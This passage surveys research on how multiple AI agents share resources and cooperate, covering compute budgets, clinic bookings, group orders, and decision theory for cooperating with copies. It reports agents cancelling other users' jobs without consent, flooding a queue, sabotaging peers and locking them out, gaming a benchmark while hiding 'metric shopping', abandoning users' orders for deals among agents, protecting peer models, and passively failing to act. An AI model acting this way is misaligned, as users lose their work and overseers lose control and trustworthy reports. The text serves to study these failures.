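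A car that maximises only its own passenger's payoff takes the motorway whatever the other car does. Its passenger gets 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes the beachfront road, and 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway. If both cars choose this way, each passenger gets 3, for a total of 6. If one car took the beachfront road instead, the total would be 8, but its own passenger's payoff would drop from 3 to 2. Passengers who make the same trip every day could take turns using the motorway and average 4 each.

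The loss can be far larger. Suppose two agents can each insist or give way. If both give way, each user gets 99, and if both insist, each gets 1. If only one insists, its user gets 100 and the other user gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, insisting gets an agent's own user 1 more, so two agents loyal to their users both insist, and each user gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the full gap between the users' best and worst outcomes, even if both agents serve their users perfectly.

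They also show that loyal agents may miss the highest total even when they cooperate perfectly. An agent can know exactly what its user prefers without knowing how much its user has at stake compared with other users. On the overnight cluster, Nadia's agent knows that she wants all 40 of her jobs finished, but not how to weigh them against Viktor's paper.

If one person owned all the jobs, the agents could ask that person to decide. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different users, is meant for cases where no such person exists and agents can't assume that the others follow the same policies or report honestly. *Draining the Energy Commons* uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for individually harmless actions by separate agents that together cause avoidable harm.

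Work may be unfinished in the morning for several reasons. Agents may have hoarded the resource, claiming more than their work needed. They may have been passive and let every job run until the tokens were gone. One agent may have taken over and stopped other people's jobs. Or the users' instructions may have conflicted, so that no agent could obey its own user without blocking another user's job. The remedy depends on the cause. A limit on claims, for example, restrains hoarders but does little for a team of passive agents.

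### One agent for everyone or one for each

Paliskara and colleagues compared the coordinator and the peer-to-peer team in 77 scenarios across four environments. They also ran a silent team, in which each user has a separate agent but the agents can't message one another. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that differences between the arrangements would reflect coordination. They tested up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba.

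The table gives the two Claude models' average scores as percentages of the best possible result.

| Environment | What counts | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release | Value of released changes | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, displaced patients rebooked | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
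| Group orders | One user's special request honored | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

Without messages, teams' results fell sharply in two of the environments. In the computing budget environment, they reached 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5, and in the group orders environment, they rarely honored the request.

On the computing budget, the coordinator beat the peer-to-peer team in all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5, but in only 20 of 25 with Sonnet 5 and 18 of 25 with Qwen3.8-max. It also fell well short of the best result. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models have trouble keeping their priorities stable when the users of one agent want conflicting things, and that they violate users' privacy more often as interactions continue.

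### Agents that never step in

The computing-budget scenarios resemble the overnight case, with four to 16 users whose jobs together need more tokens than the budget allows. Users can often compromise without losing much value. In the overnight case, the half of Viktor's jobs that fit into the budget carries 82 percent of the total value of his jobs. The agents never saw these values and had to infer the priorities from what users wrote. When Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with different values that ranked the jobs in the same order, the coordinator won almost exactly the same number of scenarios.

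Most agents in large teams never tried to act. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that tried at least once fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. In 96 percent of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to act in the last third of the night.

Doing nothing wastes tokens here because the jobs start automatically and a half-finished job is worth nothing. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. An agent in a team of 16 may have little reason to act first, since cancelling its own user's jobs could seem disloyal, cancelling another user's could seem presumptuous, and 15 other agents could act instead.

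The researchers then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only advise. Both versions raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When further instructed to rank jobs strictly by value relative to the resources they use, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Since a lead that could only advise also helped, the teams seem to have had more trouble reaching a decision than carrying one out.

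The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good, not to aim for equal shares, and to commit to a plan within 15 minutes. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The coordinator might have done just as well with the lead's instructions. The researchers also had to discard many runs because of errors at the model provider, including 121 of Sonnet 5's 200 four-user runs with a value-ranking lead in sole control.

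### Agents that stop other people's jobs

Some agents had the opposite fault of stopping other users' jobs without permission. Any agent on the cluster can cancel any job, and a log records who did it. Paliskara and colleagues counted how often an agent cancelled another user's job, or cut its workers to zero, without getting the owner's consent or telling the owner afterwards. GPT and Qwen teams did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 teams 0.59 times, and Opus 5 teams never. Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.

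Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. This makes sense, because stopping a huge, unimportant job can free capacity for everyone else that night. But the takeovers may not explain the whole difference, since a generally more active team will probably both interfere more and manage its own jobs better.

The total score also leaves out what the owner loses. An agent that cancels Rosa's job without asking doesn't know that Friday suits her, and its action would have looked the same if she had needed the results that morning. It could probably have found out by messaging her agent. The same lack of knowledge can therefore lead to takeover, when an agent guesses that a job can wait, or to passivity, when an agent is unsure and leaves the job running.

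Opus 5 also spread results among users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. But an even spread isn't always desirable when a resource is this scarce. The best plan for the overnight case gives Rosa and Omar nothing, and an agent that tries to give everyone a share may finish very little.

### Deciding what to drop

In the code-release environment, four users each want a change merged into shared software before a deadline. The agents have to fix and test the changes on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the only machine is available for 105 minutes, but the four changes need 130. The changes are a security fix, a repair that two customers are waiting for, a fix for corrupted files, and an improvement to how links display in the documentation. The best plan drops the documentation change.

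The agents already had instructions that the least critical change should wait, but the instructions didn't identify that change. Across the three scenarios, when the teams merged two changes, they merged the more valuable one first 19 to 49 percent of the time, no better than a random order. The coordinators did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues tried many remedies, and the table shows scores for some of them in the hardest scenario.

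| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no further guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a written charter and no lead | 81 | 58 |
| Agents know the release manager's order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Same, and the owner of the last change stands down | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45 | 67 |
| Same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

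A lead helped on the computing budget, but here a lead without further guidance lowered both models' scores. This may be because waiting for a lead takes up minutes that a team can't spare when it has less than two hours and needs almost all of that time for testing. The right guidance could make up for this. Both models came within five points of the best plan when everyone knew the order of priority and the lead dropped the last change at once. Opus 5's teams with a lead also beat the leaderless teams when no order was stated but the lead was told to treat the four changes as one release and to hand over testing time that would otherwise go unused.

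Without a lead, stating the order of priority was enough for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 also had to be told that the last change was out. Each scenario had only four or five runs with a stated order, so small differences between them mean little. Stating an order also requires someone with the authority to rank everyone's work. A software team has a release manager, but users from four separate companies might have no such person.

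### Patients who need someone else's appointment

In the clinic environment, 17 to 52 callers each have an agent, and the calendar is full. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient. Every agent gets a memo saying that it may move appointments on medical grounds and need only inform the agent that made the booking.

Each scenario has two versions. In the first, urgent patients explain everything in a single call, and in the second, the facts are spread over several calls. One patient, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and started an antibiotic the night before, so he needs a blood test that day. In the second version, he calls only to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions his antibiotic in passing when she later calls a different agent about her inhaler.

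Scattering the facts cut the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol's teams from 93 to 57 percent, while its coordinator's success rate fell only from 97 to 93 percent. But missing facts don't explain most of Opus 5's failures. In 57 percent of the cases its teams failed when the facts were scattered, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action and still didn't make the booking. Opus 5's agents most often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer an alternative, such as the waiting list or advice on self-care.

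These agents were too reluctant to take a resource from someone who needed it less. Paliskara and colleagues told them to check the routine bookings before ending an urgent call with anything other than a same-day visit, and to book before the call ended. Together with an instruction to act on facts from other callers, this raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, the stricter booking rule seemed to account for most of the gain, since every set of instructions that included it did about equally well. Sonnet 5 scored a further nine points higher with the instruction to act on facts from other callers than with a rule to search the calendar only once.

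With these rules, the teams beat their coordinators, which scored 84.3 and 74.2 percent, but the coordinators hadn't received the rules. The original gap may also be inflated, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

Messaging didn't help much in the clinic. Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for its messaging teams in the same runs. Every agent could read the shared calendar and patient notes, so silent agents could still pass on facts by writing them there.

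### Requests that arrive too late

In group orders, a team can fail even after the agent with the relevant fact has shared it. Four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has celiac disease, has left a note asking his agent not to spend the team's money on an expensive certified gluten-free meal for him. Two gluten-free sides are enough, and he wants the others properly fed. An order that respects his wishes costs $91.90.

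Across 25 such scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94 to 99 percent of completed orders, but had it in context, where the model could read it, in only 47 to 67 percent. A message reached an agent only when its current turn ended, unless the agent looked up the conversation itself, so a busy agent could place the order before seeing the request. Teams honored the request in 56 to 68 percent of orders when the agent had it in context, and in 19 to 36 percent when it didn't.

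Agents also interfered with one another's choices. In 65 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the model, agents made at least one edit that went against the special request, such as adding a dish the user had declined. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits. An agent that buys Darius the better meal spends money he wanted to leave for his colleagues, even though the purchase may look generous. Paliskara and colleagues also found that in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents made unsupported claims about a person, although a Claude model made that judgment too.

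House rules against early checkout and unapproved changes raised success from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5. The agents still often broke the rules. More than 90 percent of their harmful edits to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed episodes with this check, 73 percent of Opus 5's runs and 62 percent of Sonnet 5's honored the request, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they reran them without any change. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than changing nothing, with 47 and 29 percent, because a lead that hasn't read the request is no more likely to honor it than any other agent.

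A calendar agent may have good reason to withhold information, because its user's appointments are private. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five assistants on arranging meetings that sometimes required moving other commitments. The assistants scheduled 77 to 93 percent of their meetings, but they often disrupted users more than necessary, and models that sent more messages didn't reliably do better. If an assistant doesn't say how much a change would disrupt its user, it protects the user's privacy, but the group can't divide the disruption fairly.

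The evidence is mixed on whether withholding information causes the extra disruption. When commitments differed in importance, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its users' calendars and caused by far the most unnecessary disruption, but Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and caused the least.

### Flooding a queue

Anthropic produced a clear case of hoarding when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

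When a queue picks requests at random, an agent can improve its chances by sending more requests than its competitors. If four agents each ask once for the next place, each has a 25 percent chance. An agent that asks 30 times while the others ask once raises its chance to 91 percent. If all four ask 30 times, each is back at 25 percent, and the system has 120 requests to process instead of four. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood of requests, so the size of the loss is unclear.

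*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same danger when several agents share a daily pool of credits. It argues that voluntary restraint doesn't solve the problem, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't, and it recommends enforced measures such as quotas or prices.

Quotas would prevent a flood, but they don't prioritize the most important work. An equal split of the overnight budget would give each user 25 million tokens. Nadia could finish 13 of her 40 jobs, while Rosa would receive tokens she didn't need that night, and too few to finish her job. Transferable quotas would work better, provided Rosa's agent offers its share to someone else.

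Agents can also block one another without asking for too much. If one holds a database and waits for a test machine, while another holds the machine and waits for the database, neither can continue. Engineers call this deadlock, and it depends more on the order in which agents act than on their willingness to share. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found that agents can deadlock when they claim resources at the same moment, but four of the six agents tested avoided it completely when they took turns.

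### Coding agents that keep to their own files

Agents can avoid conflict by staying away from shared resources. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. It measured how many proposed changes each group merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because a typical agent worked almost entirely on files it had written itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while also doing a fair amount of work on shared files.

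Agents that kept to separate files weren't strictly withholding anything, since every agent could read the shared code. Human programmers also divide up files. This can cause problems when one agent's part has to fit another's, or when an agent sees a fault in a file it doesn't edit. All the games were poor, so the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 5's greater sharing led to a better product. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

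All these agents had the same goal, so disloyalty to a user can't explain their behavior. They failed to combine their work although none had a reason to withhold it, just as participants in hidden-profile tests failed to mention some facts.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In a third experiment, Anthropic gave agents instructions that they couldn't all carry out. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first none knew about the others, so each saw its work disappear for no apparent reason. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

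With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, removed one another's access and disguised their own programs. They were in conflict because each was trying to finish its assignment and the program could end up in only one language, not because they were competing for computing power or money.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful truces, the agents recognized that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage, apologized and asked a person to intervene.

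In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent locked the others out and only later restored their access, which the final outcome alone does not show. A more capable agent can take over faster, so it may do damage before it realizes that the others are following orders too. The resulting waste is similar to that from fighting between self-interested agents, but here a single question to the people who gave the orders could have prevented it.

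Anthropic suspects that to reach a good settlement, an agent must consider what the others are trying to do and know when to stop and ask a human. Passivity is a fault on the overnight cluster, where somebody has to act, but standing down can be right when the orders themselves conflict. If only one user can get what they asked for, a better allocation can't help. Somebody with authority over all three users has to choose, and if nobody has that authority, the users need a procedure they all accept.

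Several groups of Mythos 5 agents came up with the idea of holding a tournament to see which programming language made the program run best, and agreed that the winner would keep the code. In one tournament, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions to honor the deal the agents had made among themselves.

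## Whether agents share more with copies and peers

The three agents that sabotaged one another over a programming language all ran on the same model. This fits poorly with a well-known argument that copies should find it easier than strangers to cooperate. Each copy can expect the other to choose as it does, so neither can hope to keep its own resource and also receive the other's. The argument matters in practice because many users pick one of a few leading models, so their agents often meet others that run on the same model.

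### Why a copy might cooperate

Suppose two agents play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability p. By cooperating, it gets 3 if the choices match and 0 if they don't, or 3p on average. By defecting, it gets 1 if they match and 5 if they don't, or 5 − 4p on average. Cooperating is better when

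3p > 5 − 4p, which rearranges to p > 5/7, or about 71 percent.

At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 2/3 in the earlier computing-time example, where an agent that keeps its block and receives the other's ends up with 4 instead of 5.

This calculation uses the agent's own choice as evidence about the other agent's choice, which evidential decision theory allows. Causal decision theory doesn't, because it holds that an agent should consider only the effects of its choice, and neither agent's choice affects the other's. Defecting gives an agent a better result whatever the other does, just as keeping the block did in the computing-time game. On this view, similarity between two agents should change what each expects the other to do, but not what it does itself.

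Evidential theorists can reply that two causal reasoners who are copies of each other end up with 1 each, while two evidential ones get 3 each. Causal theorists answer that each evidential reasoner was facing a cooperator and could have had 5 by defecting. But two software agents running the same deterministic program on the same input can't give different answers. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, therefore has an agent choose as if it were setting the program's output everywhere the program runs.

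Language-model agents rarely match that closely, because their models usually pick words partly at random and their contexts differ. Past behavior is also an unreliable guide to p. Suppose two agents have met 100 times and both defected every time. Their choices always matched, but neither has any evidence of whether the other would match its cooperation.

### From superrationality to similarity scores

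The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning that applies when p is 1 "superrationality". Two perfect reasoners with the same problem must reach the same answer, so they can only end up with 3 each or 1 each, and both choose to cooperate. This requires the players to be in equivalent positions, to reason in the same way, and to know this about each other. A player that only pretends to be superrational can get 5 by defecting against one that is.

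The overnight cluster doesn't meet the first condition, even if all four agents run on the same model. Rosa's agent has to decide whether to reveal that her job can wait. Nadia's agent has no such fact to reveal, so its choices are a poor guide to what Rosa's agent will do.

Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without treating their own choices as evidence of each other's. In a program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, each user submits a program that reads the other user's program before choosing. Suppose both programs cooperate with an exact copy and defect against anything else. Each user then gets a payoff of 3. A user who switches programs faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Causal decision theorists can accept this, because changing one program causes the other to behave differently.

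When programs read each other's code to decide whether to cooperate, their users have to be sure that the code shown is the code that runs. An exact comparison also fails if the programs differ by a single space. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, add that agents rarely have full access to each other's workings. This approach is especially hard for neural networks, because at least one of the two networks would have to take in a network as large as itself, and most successful models are far larger than their inputs. Full access also makes many outcomes besides cooperation stable, including some that are worse for the players than the game's ordinary equilibria.

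Oesterheld and colleagues therefore give each agent only a single number, which measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. Their main example uses the payoffs of the computing-time game. Each user chooses a threshold, and the user's agent cooperates if its number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two users' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

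If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each user gets 3. Suppose one user lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9 so that it defects occasionally. That agent now cooperates 80 percent of the time. But the thresholds now differ by 0.1, so the other agent cooperates only 90 percent of the time. The first user gains 0.2 from defecting more and loses 0.3 from the other agent's response, so they get 2.9 instead of 3.

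With this kind of error, cooperation is stable only if helping gives the other user at least twice what the helper gives up. The agents also need a reliable measure of the right kind of similarity. Mutual defection is also stable, and Oesterheld and colleagues found that agents usually ended up defecting against each other when they started from random settings and took turns adapting. Agents that had first practiced cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

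### What models do with a similarity score

Language models often cooperate more when told that the other agent reasons like them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models on a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Other prompts included a score, from 0 to 100 percent, for how similarly the other agent reasoned about such problems. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent.

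The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as a causal theorist would. GPT-4o chose partly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at a score of 80 percent, but its rate fell back to zero at higher scores. There were only ten trials for each score, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

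The models that cooperated seem to have done so mainly out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they regularly cited their own payoff but hardly ever the total for both players, and they used superrational arguments more often as the score rose. They also responded to the stakes. When the researchers increased the benefit that cooperating gave the other player by 3 points, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost every time once the score reached just 10 to 30 percent.

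The formula for p predicts a smaller shift, with the threshold falling only from 75 to 60 percent. The researchers' own theory fits better. It assumes that the other agent will defect unless it follows this agent in switching to cooperation. The theory treats the score as the probability that the other agent will follow. In the original game, switching is then worth 2 times that probability and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50 percent. With the extra 3 points, switching is worth 5 times the probability, so the threshold falls to 20 percent.

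Gemini and Claude behaved almost the same whether the researchers told them a score was based on moral dilemmas, personality tests, exam questions or random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored the scores based on chance, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100 percent. An agent could therefore exploit models like these for their resources by inventing a high score.

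Real similarity scores led to very different results depending on the test used. When the researchers told pairs of models how often they had given the same answers to moral dilemmas, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. When the score came from a very hard exam, they achieved almost none, because their answers differed too much. But when the models judged one another's exam answers and reasoning themselves, they rated one another as highly similar and cooperated much more. Such judgments may help unfamiliar agents cooperate, but they can also lead an agent to trust a partner that behaves quite differently.

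### Matching when agents should differ

Choosing alike helps only if the agents should make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games without messages and told them that the other players ran on the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst stable outcome in which all players follow the same strategy (the worst symmetric equilibrium). In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and most of the smaller models with downloadable weights also scored above 0 in both.

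In games that reward players for choosing differently, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. Two agents with the same information and habits have no obvious way to decide which should give way. The same problem can arise when two agents find the same free testing machine and both claim it or both leave it unused. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, also found that language models coordinate extremely well on the same action but are worse than people at keeping their actions different when that is rewarded.

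Sinishaw and colleagues did not include a comparison group that didn't know who the other players were, so their scores measure how well copies coordinate, but not how much knowing they faced a copy contributed. Performance was also much worse in games with four to six agents, and teams at work are often at least that large, but the researchers tested only the smaller models in those games.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

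*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) included the comparison that Sinishaw and colleagues lacked. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each model received 10 points per round, and the software multiplied the pot by 1.6. The researchers told each model in some games that it was playing another AI agent, and in others that it was playing itself.

A selfish model that believes it faces a copy has a good reason to contribute. If both players give everything, each gets 16 points in a round, and if neither gives anything, each gets 10. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver gets 8 and the other gets 18. By the same calculation as before, an agent that can only give everything or nothing should give everything when p, the probability that the other player makes the same choice, is above 62.5 percent.

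In the first two studies, a model told that it faced itself was actually facing a different model. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The first study repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for reasoning before each contribution. The second reworded the instructions and dropped both the reminders and the request for reasoning. The table shows how many more or fewer points per round each model gave when it was told that it faced itself.

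| Model | Both told to help the group: first study | Second study | Both told to be selfish: first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models told to be selfish gave more to a supposed copy, as the argument predicts, but models told to help the group gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of betrayal by an equally capable opponent. The reminders may also have made the name seem like a warning. In one game, Sonnet 4 mentioned the "SEVENTH reminder" and wrote that the wording increasingly emphasized competition. Most of the effects shrank in the second study and some reversed, so the prompt's wording seems to have mattered at least as much as the opponent's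 supposed identity.

In the third study, four copies of the same model played together, so the claim that a model was playing with itself was true. When instructed to help the group, copies of Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round if they knew they were playing with copies, and copies of Llama gave up to 1.5 more. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also gave more, but selfish copies of Llama gave less, and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Across the studies, models often change how much they give when they know or believe they are playing with themselves, but the direction of the change is inconsistent.

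The cause is also uncertain, because the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were playing themselves. Some remarked that both players were AIs with similar abilities, but an agent might conclude from this either that the other will cooperate too or that the other is clever enough to exploit it.

### Defecting at the same moment

Agents can also make the same choice without considering how alike they are. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts often act alike even when they have many options. In one early trial of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to make something impressive, and more than half built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have talked and divided up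 the ideas, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't report numbers or say why they defected when they did, but the result illustrates a weakness in the argument for cooperating with copies. If p is high, the agents will probably get either 3 each or 1 each, depending on whether their shared habits lead them to cooperate or defect.

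In a repeated game, copies can lose points by sharing a habit of defecting. Suppose two copies cooperate for seven rounds of a ten-round game, and each then decides to defect just before it expects the other to. Because they have the same plan, both defect in round eight, and each gets 1 point instead of the 5 it would have got by defecting alone. If neither cooperates again, each finishes with 24 points instead of the 30 it would have had if both had cooperated throughout.

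An agent that recognized this would have a reason to keep cooperating, even without the threat of retaliation that keeps repeated favors going. Causal decision theorists would still reject that reason in the last round. Similarity can also help agents cooperate against other people's interests, as when competing sellers settle on the same high price.

A designer therefore can't assume that agents will share just because they are copies of the same model. If copies run on a shared computing cluster, a common habit of leaving capacity free would help all the users, but a common habit of claiming too much would exhaust the capacity faster than a mix of models would. Testing a single agent's generosity also isn't enough, because a choice that does little harm when one agent makes it can be disastrous when hundreds make it together.

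### Why agents help their peers

In two 2026 studies, agents went beyond their instructions to benefit other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR, found that agents in a July incident at OpenAI helped their peers, some to the detriment of their own tasks. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, reports that models acted to protect other models without being told to.

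One explanation is that the agents had the same goal. An agent that needs the same answer as its peers may benefit from helping them find it. Among the motives METR identified in the agents' reasoning, the hope of learning something useful was far more common than a wish to help peers. But a shared goal doesn't fully explain why an agent would give up its own chance of success. Some agents gave up little, because they already thought they had little chance left. Others wrote that helping would do nothing for them but would be altruistic.

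The models may instead be imitating people. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human data and that people are "protective by default". If so, a model should protect a human colleague about as readily as another AI. The available evidence suggests that it does, which also makes a special loyalty among AIs less likely. However, imitation could also explain selfish behavior, because models have also learned from examples of people competing, hoarding and betraying one another.

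Peer pressure is another possible explanation. In the OpenAI incident, some agents urged others to make sacrifices, and an agent trained to follow instructions may treat a peer's request much like a user's order. Pressure could explain why a reluctant agent gave in, but not why agents gave help that nobody requested. It also doesn't fit the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study well, because the models there had information only about their past dealings with a peer.

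Reasoning about copies might explain some cooperation between agents running on the same model, since each could expect the others to help if it helped. But METR's tally of the agents' motives, which includes helping peers and returning favors, has no category for this reasoning. The reasoning also doesn't explain well why models protected other models. They protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, which looks more like gratitude or a habit of returning favors than an expectation that the peer would make the same choice. Protecting a peer also doesn't require the peer to choose anything.

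None of these explanations requires the models to have feelings for one another. Yujin Potter, one of the Berkeley researchers, said that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. Critics quoted by Axios said the models may have recognized they were in a simulation. The agents' written reasoning can't show which explanation is right, because the reasons a model writes down don't always determine what it does.

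Two experiments help separate the effect of likeness from that of shared goals. Anthropic's three agents were close copies with incompatible orders, and they fought. In the experiment with similarity scores, agents with separate goals cooperated once a prompt told them how alike they were. Likeness alone evidently doesn't prevent conflict, and it seems to encourage deliberate cooperation mainly when something draws an agent's attention to it. In ordinary work, an agent sees its own user's request and a list of jobs competing for the same budget, and it may never consider that the agents running those jobs are likely to choose as it does.

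## How training and instructions set the default

An agent that doesn't consider who else is using the cluster still has habits from its training. Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly written by people. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, and finally reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass a test. Any of these stages could make the model more or less willing to share, and so could training alongside other agents.

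### Habits from human text

People often write about returning favors and condemning cheats, so a model that imitates them should tend to cooperate even before anyone trains it to be helpful. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found this tendency in Llama-3-8B, a small model, by checking which choice it favored after each layer of its computation in a prisoner's dilemma. The pretrained version favored cooperation by the thirteenth layer, was almost certain by the last few, and cooperated. The version that Meta had also trained to follow instructions favored cooperation too until the final layer, which shifted it back towards defection, so instruction training had restrained a tendency the model already had.

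*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three points in their training. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds and the payoffs favored cooperation most.

| Cooperative choice | After pretraining | After imitating good answers | After preference or reward training |
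|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a common pot | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Take less from a common resource | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Pay to help two partners | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 81% | 85% |

Some of the pretrained models' cooperation may be random, since a model that picks between two options at random cooperates half the time. When they could give up some of their own payoff to help two partners, they helped 53 or 54 percent of the time, regardless of how much the help was worth. But random choice can't explain the rates of 81 and 87 percent in the last two rows.

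Human text also can't easily explain why finished models differ so much, because developers train on similar collections of it. In Affonso's experiment, models with very different cooperation rates performed similarly in coordination games. The four larger Claude models each cooperated 69 to 71.5 percent of the time. Affonso attributes the similarities to shared text and the differences to each company's later training, but comparing finished models can't confirm this.

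### Training to help one user

Training a model to satisfy whoever is writing to it could either increase or reduce sharing. The model may treat another agent's message like a user's request and hand over whatever the agent asks for. But if its training examples rarely include anyone except the user, it may also learn to give other people's interests little weight.

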